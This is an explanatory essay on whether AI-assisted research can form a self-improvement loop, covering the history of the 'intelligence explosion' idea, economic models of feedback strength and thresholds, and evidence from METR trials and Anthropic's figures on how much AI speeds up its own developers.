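# Can AI-Assisted Research Create a Self-Improvement Loop, and Can Its Strength Be Measured from Public Information?

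## What a self-improvement loop is and what its strength means

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build the next one. The idea dates from the early 1960s, but it has become practical now that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Some feedback of this kind is ordinary, since engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. The disagreement is about how strong the feedback is in AI. A weak loop gives research a temporary boost, while a strong enough one keeps progress accelerating even if the developers hire nobody and buy no more computing power.

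### One phrase, several meanings

The statistician I. J. Good described an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine as intelligent as a gifted human, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

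Good's better-known argument appeared in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument needs the design step to repeat, with each machine building a better successor. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that Good left this implicit.

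The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who used the phrase from 2001, with popularizing it and plausibly with coining it. According to Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Yudkowsky's 2008 writings concern a program that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with, as if a person with a poor working memory could enlarge it. Today's models do not understand their own workings in that way. When they contribute to AI research, they may mostly curate data, tune settings and improve training environments, much as human researchers do. Lermen still expects this to speed up AI development substantially, but Yudkowsky's argument for a very fast takeoff does not apply unchanged to this kind of improvement.

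Usage has since become looser. A note for the model evaluator METR, by two researchers who also co-wrote the economics paper, identifies three meanings. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback from models to model-building. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The third meaning is full autonomy, as in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which describes a system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

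People can therefore describe the same facts in opposite ways, and the four statements below can all be true. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that recursive self-improvement "may already be underway", on the grounds that AI has contributed to AI design for years. A month later Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet." Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the loop "has already started". Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier* sets Amodei's statement beside a more doubtful one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who says it remains to be seen whether the loop can close without a human in it.

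Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists both among the competing terms used in about thirty publications. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise distinguishes progress toward recursive self-improvement from "full" recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) uses the term for models that build their successors "with little human intervention", which falls between Clark's two versions. Cunningham and colleagues drop the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is. That seems the better question, because its answer is a quantity that can change from year to year.

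### Once round the loop

Suppose a company finishes training a model. Its researchers use many copies of it to write code, run tests and analyse results, which speeds up their research. The research produces better training methods. The company uses these methods and a large amount of computing power to train a stronger model, and the cycle starts again.

The middle of this cycle depends on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (computing power) needed to reach a given capability. If a new method achieves the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

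The loop uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces the final model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often on trial models that are never released. Inference compute runs trained models, which here means the AI systems that do research. The same company has to pay for all three, and a shortage of any one can weaken the whole loop. For example, thousands of AI systems doing research without enough chips for experiments would produce many hypotheses but be able to test few of them. Economists who model the loop combine human labour, AI labour and experiment compute into a single quantity called research effort.

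Capability is harder to measure. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours two years later. Both measures have flaws, and neither directly measures skill at improving AI, which matters most here. A model could become much better at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work whose quality is harder to judge.

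Economists express how strongly each link responds to the one before it as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more research effort brings 0.5 per cent more improvement, the elasticity is 0.5.

A loop's strength is the product of the responses at each of its links. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable. Suppose also that each 1 per cent of capability adds 2 per cent to research effort, and each 1 per cent of research effort eventually adds 0.8 per cent to algorithmic efficiency. The original 1 per cent rise would then lead to a further rise of 0.5 × 2 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent, so the loop strength would be 0.8. The measure is scaled so that progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs when the strength is above 1. One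 weak link can keep the whole loop weak even if the others are strong. If the first figure were 0.1, the strength would be 0.16. The METR researchers think the least certain link is the one from a more capable model to faster algorithmic progress.

### Four claims that sound alike

People often confuse four claims about AI's role in AI research. The weakest is that AI helps the people who build it, and nobody close to the field disputes it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where staff of leading companies confirmed that they use their own models heavily. One researcher described getting results in 30 minutes, on well-chosen tasks, that would otherwise have taken hours. Some observers took such accounts as signs that Good's loop had begun, while others compared the tools to spreadsheets replacing paper. The accounts are consistent with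 both views, because they show that AI helps AI research but give little evidence of how strong the effect is.

To assess the bolder claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress, we need to distinguish two measures. The labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, and the capability acceleration is how many times faster models improve than they did in an earlier reference period. The labour speed-up can be much larger. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because the experiments still take as long as before. OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its own figures on code and experiments. Even a true doubling of progress may be a one-time increase. A company that now makes two years' worth of progress every year, and stays at that rate, has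 gained a great deal, but its progress is no longer accelerating.

Another claim is that AI can do AI research on its own. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the ability to autonomously make improvements that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Meeting this definition would show that AI can do the work, but not how fast the work goes or whether it speeds up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, first describes systems that could replace a company's remote research staff, and then treats runaway progress as a separate hypothesis about what such systems would cause.

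The strongest of the four claims is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. That condition matters because AI companies have been hiring quickly and buying chips even faster, so the extra spending may explain much or all of any acceleration in model improvement.

Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation. Even if people kept a part in every project, the loop could be strong enough if AI's contribution grew sufficiently with each generation. The acceleration might not last, because a scarce input could weaken one link and turn it into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord's paper for Forethought shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without becoming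 infinite in finite time.

### The premise missing from Good's argument

Machines that design better machines do not necessarily produce the explosion Good inferred, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine's successor improves on it by one unit, the next successor adds half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds two units.

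Diminishing returns of this kind are plausible because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Better machines can do more research, but the remaining improvements may also require more research, and Good's conclusion holds only if research capacity grows faster than the research required. The editor of the volume containing the 1962 essay added a note suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress. Good's argument needs a premise like the "proportionality thesis" that the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010. This thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That is an empirical claim that could be false, so "unquestionably" is much too strong.

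In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that the question was open and reframed it in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a system gets from using its improved abilities on itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose at each stage and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

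Yudkowsky sketched the corresponding possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", each round of reinvestment adds so little that total improvement soon levels off. In the "combustion", AI contributes to steady exponential growth of the kind the world economy has long had. In the "explosion", returns are so high that growth exceeds all human precedent. The comparison with a reactor is inexact in one respect, since neutrons in a reactor just above the threshold multiply at a constant percentage rate, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires the percentage rate itself to rise. In both cases, though, a small change in one number can separate a process that settles down from one that doesn't.

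Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate the threshold in advance, and he had instruments to track the approach to it. Yudkowsky noted that nobody has a comparable understanding of how intelligent systems improve. Outsiders also lack adequate measurements. Public benchmarks, as Anthropic acknowledges, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That takes direct evidence from inside the companies, and what outsiders have of it comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases", in the words of Toner and colleagues. Participants in their workshop could not agree on whether progress would accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that more data alone would resolve the dispute, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. OpenAI has called for companies, including itself, to be required to publicly track their progress toward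 recursive self-improvement. The next questions are what determines the loop's strength and how much of the evidence about it anyone outside a handful of companies can see.

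## When feedback makes progress accelerate

Most attempts to calculate the loop's strength start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it relates the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves to the research effort going in and to the efficiency already achieved. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the Jones law is then

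rate of improvement of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the monthly improvement. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the monthly improvement by only 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects future progress. When β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, usually because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

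### Why fixed effort means fading growth

Dividing both sides of the law by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). If a company keeps its research effort fixed and β is 1, its growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, so a first doubling that takes six months is followed by one of twelve months and another of twenty-four. For any positive β, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls, more slowly when β is smaller. If β were zero, fixed effort would give steady exponential growth, and if β were negative, progress would accelerate without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, which implies a positive β.

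To keep growth steady, a company must increase R^λ as fast as A^β rises. If λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, it must quadruple its effort each time efficiency doubles. The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In this example, r is 0.5. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so with good data, one could estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Published central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4.

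### When the researchers are copies of the model

If AI systems did all of a company's research using a fixed stock of chips, a new method that halved the compute needed to run each AI researcher would let the company run twice as many. Research effort would therefore rise in proportion to efficiency.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the consequences with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling had taken only three papers, two researchers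 would have finished it in a month and a half, and progress would have accelerated. Progress slows when the work required more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency, and accelerates when it less than doubles.

The Jones law gives the same answer. Replacing R with cA, where c is the fixed stock of compute, makes the growth rate c^λ × A^(λ−β). The λ in the exponent of A comes from the growing workforce, and the −β from the growing difficulty of research. Growth therefore speeds up exactly when λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. At r = 1, efficiency grows exponentially. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold.

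Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.89 times as long at r = 1.2 and about 1.35 times as long at r = 0.7.

| Return to research (r) | First four doublings (months) | Total gain after two years | Total gain after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | about 8-fold | about 22-fold |
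| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | about 31-fold | about 240,000-fold |

The three cases diverge enormously over four years but are much harder to tell apart over two. In the first two years, the average growth rate at r = 1.2 is only about 1.7 times the rate at r = 0.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. With data this imprecise, an outsider could mistake an accelerating loop for a fading one even after observing it for two years.

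At r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to only about 55 months. Under the equation, efficiency would then be infinite, and the fortieth doubling would already have to take only about two days. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why growth would probably not follow the equation that far. Designing, training and testing each new system takes time. If each cycle of the loop has a minimum length, only a finite number of cycles fit into 55 months, and each adds a finite amount. Ord considers such a minimum very likely. In one plausible sequence, growth accelerates, possibly dramatically, while the cycles get shorter, then settles into a very fast exponential once they reach the minimum.

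In this model, the return to research determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it does. If r stays at 1.2 and λ falls to 0.5, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the last instead of 89 per cent, and the doubling times sum to about 107 months.

This derivation makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that research effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. The two often improve together, but may not improve equally. Epoch AI points out that the model also assumes thinking is the only input to research, so it overstates the case for acceleration if experiments matter and do not become cheaper.

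The other assumption is that extra researchers always help by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this with the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A project can absorb only so much research effort at any moment, though better tools for dividing and combining work raise that limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the effort available, r above 1 is still enough for acceleration. If it rises more slowly, the acceleration may be weaker, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. So r above 1 would no longer guarantee an explosion from software alone, though r below 1 would still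 rule one out. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied.

### The general condition

The simple case leaves people out of the research, and it counts only the number of AI researchers, ignoring any improvement in their ability. Cunningham and colleagues relax both assumptions by putting capability between efficiency and research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

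return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Both responses are elasticities, and the product of the three factors is the loop strength. The condition comes from the effects of a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, A, on the rate of improvement. The Jones law gives a direct effect of 1 − β per cent. Better models add an indirect effect, in per cent, of λ times the product of the two responses. The growth rate of A is the rate of improvement divided by A, so it rises only if the two effects together exceed 1 per cent. This requires λ times the product of the two responses to be larger than β, and dividing by β gives the condition. In the fully automated case above, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition becomes r > 1.

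The first factor, the return to research (r), measures the long-run effect of research effort, including the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 1 per cent above its previous path, its efficiency eventually becomes r per cent higher. The parameter λ measures the immediate effect of extra effort.

The second factor is the percentage by which total research effort rises when models become 1 per cent more capable. It depends on how much of the research AI does as well as on how good the AI is. If making a model 1 per cent more capable is equivalent to running 2 per cent more copies of the old one, and AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, total effort rises by only about 0.2 per cent. If AI labour accounts for half of spending, total effort rises by about 1 per cent. The loop can therefore strengthen because a company shifts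 its budget towards AI labour, even if models improve no faster than before. This calculation assumes that the company divides its budget sensibly, so that each input's share of spending reflects what it contributes.

The third factor is the percentage gain in capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. Its value means little on its own, because capability has no natural unit. Redefining the capability scale so that every percentage gain counted double would double the third factor and halve the second, leaving their product unchanged. Rapid improvement on some index therefore doesn't show how strong the loop is without an estimate of how much a one-point gain on that index helps research.

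Any of the three factors can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration by the loop's strength at a given moment, so a growth spurt can qualify while it lasts. Their tentative calibration puts the current strength below 1. Tadepalli's stricter definition requires the growth rate to keep rising as technology advances without limit.

Tadepalli's model also shows how the second factor can weaken. It divides research into many tasks and describes AI by the share of those tasks it can do and how much work it gets from each unit of compute on them. If people must still do half of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour could only double research output, by freeing people to concentrate on their half. The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly substitute for one another. If the elasticity of substitution, a standard measure of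 how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, output could at most quadruple. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that people must do keeps shrinking fast enough to raise this ceiling.

The opposite failure is also possible. AI might learn to do ever more tasks without becoming cheaper to run. The company would then spread the same AI workforce over more kinds of work, and total research effort could never exceed that of its people plus a fixed number of AI researchers. In this model, both kinds of progress must be fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other. The human share must approach zero quickly enough but never has to reach it, so the model does not require full automation.

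### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

A company's announcement that its pace of research has doubled is important, but its feedback loop may still be far below the threshold. For example, the fully automated company with r = 0.7 has doublings that take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months. If a new tool doubled its research effort overnight, the next doublings would take 3, 4.0, 5.4 and 7.3 months. Progress would be much faster at first, but within about nine months the pace would fall back to its level just before the tool arrived. It would then keep falling, because the tool brought progress forward without changing r.

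Real companies also keep hiring people and buying chips, which hides the fading. A company might maintain a six-month doubling time by steadily expanding its staff and computing power, with λ and β both equal to 1 and no feedback from AI. If a one-off doubling of labour productivity doubled its total research effort, its pace of progress would double at first, then fall to 1.33 times the old pace after six months and 1.14 times after a year. The company would eventually return to its old pace but stay about six months ahead of its previous path.

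Feedback can also sustain the faster pace without the loop reaching the threshold. If the loop strength S stays constant below 1 and outside inputs keep growing at a constant rate, the Jones law implies that growth settles at 1/(1 − S) times the rate those inputs would produce without feedback. At S = 0.5 progress runs twice as fast, and at S = 0.8 five times as fast. The faster pace would still depend on growth in outside inputs, so progress would begin to slow if the company stopped expanding its staff and compute.

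A doubled pace is therefore consistent with a one-off gain, a steady loop at half the critical strength, or the early months of an accelerating loop. These cases can't be distinguished by the capability acceleration at a single moment, only by how the pace changes as models improve, after allowing for growth in outside inputs. A labour speed-up is even less direct evidence, since it covers only one input to research and omits the other links in the loop.

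Progress can still be fast and dangerous below the threshold. Forethought describes a case where software doubles in one month when AI first fully automates the research, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson say this is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in the most advanced systems, which also benefits from more and better hardware. In their scenario, this improvement would come when AI systems could already replace human AI researchers.

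### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

The models so far treat feedback as immediate, although a company may need months to turn a research result into a better model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. The central quantity is a reproduction number, which works like the one for an infectious disease. It measures how much further improvement each small improvement generates over successive development cycles. Above 1 the effects grow, and below 1 they die away. The formula is

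R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is the percentage gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring if nothing got in the way. The fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system is χ (chi), which Burtsev calls operational closure. σ (sigma) is the percentage by which the same improvement makes further progress harder. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 1 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5.

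Operational closure is different from autonomy. A company can have high closure with people involved throughout if its staff check AI-written code quickly and put the good parts into the next model, while a fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its results fail their tests.

The reproduction number is nearly the same quantity as the loop strength. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. If that cost falls at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency rises, σ is the same as β in the Jones law, and χa is λ multiplied by the two responses in the general condition. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues reached their closely related threshold independently. The agreement suggests that the algebra is right, but it isn't evidence about AI, because both models assume the same kinds of forces.

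In the basic version of the model, extra staff or chips speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number, so they don't move the company across the threshold. The company gets the benefits of feedback sooner but also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and these two effects on the reproduction number cancel. In practice, more compute could also strengthen the feedback itself, for instance by letting the company test more AI-generated ideas.

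The delay matters most just above the threshold. A company might double its efficiency every six months, with β = 1, a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month lag before a better model speeds up research. According to Burtsev's equations, its pace of progress would at first rise by only about 8 per cent a year. A new training method, a change in the benchmarks or a large purchase of chips could easily hide an increase that small, so the company's results might not show that it had crossed the threshold. More research capacity cannot fully remove the delay, because a gain can multiply by at most 1.1 in each six-month cycle, or about 21 per cent a year.

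This argument is convincing if the loop strengthens gradually, but weaker if its strength jumps, perhaps because one new model can do a large part of the research. With a reproduction number of 2 and the same lag, the company's pace would initially rise at nearly 90 per cent a year, which would be easy to notice.

Burtsev also simulates fast progress below the threshold, tracking how long AI takes to reach two levels of capability, labelled artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Without feedback, AI reaches them after 24 and 96 years. With feedback that never reaches the threshold, it takes about 21 and 74 years. In a third simulation, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches the first level, yet AI still reaches that level after 13 years. These times are only illustrative, because Burtsev had no data from which to estimate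 the strength of the feedback. But the simulations do show that how many years feedback saves is a separate question from whether the reproduction number is above the threshold.

### Several firms in one loop

AI companies read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes use the same models and tools. An improvement at one company can therefore speed up research at another, whose results may later help the first. This can make the feedback loop across the industry stronger than the loop within any single company.

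Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two firms leads to 0.7 units of further improvement at the same firm and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each firm has a loop strength of 0.7, so its gains shrink each round. When the firms affect each other, one unit at the first firm produces 1.1 units across the two. Those 1.1 units produce 1.21 in the next round, and the total keeps growing. For a larger group, Burtsev puts all such effects into a matrix, a table with a row and a column for each firm. The group's loop strength is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which improvements eventually multiply each round.

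Two of Burtsev's scenarios compare closed and open research. In the closed scenario, three laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold on its own. In the open one, every firm is below the threshold, but they share a great deal. AI takes about 6.1 years to get from the first capability mark to the second in the closed scenario and 2.8 in the open one, even though the open scenario assumes a fifth less research effort. These inputs are again illustrative, and real companies choose how much to share. A firm that believed its loop was close to the threshold would have a strong reason to share less.

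When firms share ideas, the measured strength of the feedback depends on whether the investigator studies one firm or the whole industry. In the two-firm example, an investigator with full access to one firm would find a strength of 0.7, because the ideas it took from its rival would look like an outside input. The investigator might conclude that the feedback was fading, even though progress across the industry was accelerating.

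Improvements also pass between fields, and between AI and the wider economy. Better AI can help to design chips, and the revenue it earns can pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This kind of result can occur even if the strength of the software loop is below 1, because AI's earnings increase the supply of compute. A company could therefore fail the test for self-sustaining acceleration, which holds compute fixed, but its progress could still accelerate as long as revenue from its models funded enough new chips.

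## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

The first step in the loop is that a more capable model adds research labour. Estimates of this effect range from a slowdown of about a fifth, which METR measured among experienced programmers in early 2025, to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff were informally reporting by November 2026. Models improved greatly in between, but the estimates also differ because people use "speed-up" for several different quantities.

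### What counts as a speed-up

The simplest measure is how much time AI saves on one task. If AI lets a researcher write a script in one hour instead of six, that task is six times faster, but the rest of the researcher's work may not speed up.

Companies often report the volume of output, such as lines of code. Volume can grow faster than the value of the work, because people start using AI for tasks that were not worth doing by hand. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic's engineers used Claude to make more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work would not have been done otherwise, so counting it as four years of labour overstates what the company gained.

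The loop depends on how much AI increases the value of people's work, which is harder to measure than speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. METR had expected an even larger gap. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, that person does 3.9 weeks' work in a week, even if the website hardly matters.

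Making researchers faster is also different from adding more of them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines the first, serial speed-up, with a thought experiment in which a company could give up its AI tools and in return have all its staff do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. The serial speed-up is how many times faster the staff would have to be for the company to be indifferent between the two. Parallel labour is defined the same way, but with extra staff instead of extra speed.

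A serial speed-up, in which everyone works faster, helps much more than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor. Extra researchers still have to wait for earlier steps to finish, while faster researchers finish every step sooner, provided the experiments keep up. Under the Jones law with λ = 0.5, a company would need four times as many researchers to match a doubling of everyone's speed. AI has both effects, since it finishes some steps sooner and lets one person run several projects at once. The labour speed-up refers to the serial speed-up, so a researcher who supervises ten AI agents does not necessarily have a labour speed-up of ten.

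### Why the slow parts dominate

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. The work that AI did not speed up now takes 71 per cent of the researcher's time, so making AI even faster at the rest can save at most 8 more hours.

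| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The law also helps check claims of large speed-ups. If AI makes someone four times faster overall, the work it doesn't speed up must have taken less than a quarter of the original time, and for a twelvefold speed-up, less than a twelfth.

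Anthropic has run into this limit. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic addressed the review bottleneck with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. When tested on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. A company can therefore raise the limit by using AI for the slow steps too, though it still needs people for whatever the AI misses.

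Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people do more of the tasks that have become faster. This shift can raise the gain above the law's prediction if the extra work is useful, and it makes the gain harder to measure.

### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew. They listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

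In a trial that METR (2026) recounts, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers nevertheless believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, an error of some 40 percentage points. They also seem to have written more code with AI. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, puts the increase in lines added at between 1.2 and 2.6 times.

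The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it concerns models from early 2025 and developers who often had little practice with them. But the gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed still matters, because most later evidence from inside AI companies is people's estimates of their own productivity.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new recruits. Both intervals include zero effect, running from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new recruits.

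The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. For example, a developer might have seven ten-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5 per cent of the time, and three twenty-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI would save 44 per cent of the time across all ten tasks, but the trial would measure a saving of only 5 per cent if the developer held back the three long ones.

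METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to turn down the work. Developers who ran agents in the background found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. That is a reasonable reading of the trial and the interviews together, but the recorded times alone don't establish it. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure programmers on open-source projects, and coding makes up a different share of their work than it does of AI research.

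### Counting code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed figures any AI company has volunteered about its own engineers. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That increase alone is weak evidence that engineers work faster. An engineer who used to spend three hours writing code and now spends three hours instructing Claude and correcting its work has saved no time, even though Claude writes nearly all of the code.

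The amount of code per engineer is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it does not reward people for writing more lines. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

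How much eight times the code speeds up a researcher depends on what the extra code is worth. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, faster coding could at most double the number of finished projects, and therefore the amount of code. So an eightfold rise means that engineers now produce much more code for each hour of other work.

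Kwa estimates this with a standard economic formula in which research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. With other work unchanged, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. The answer barely depends on how well code can replace other work, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5, the eightfold rise implies that researchers code 23 times faster but now spend 17 per cent of their time on it, for an overall gain of 2.75 times. If it is 2, they code less than five times faster and spend 83 per cent of their time on it, for a gain of 2.91 times. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

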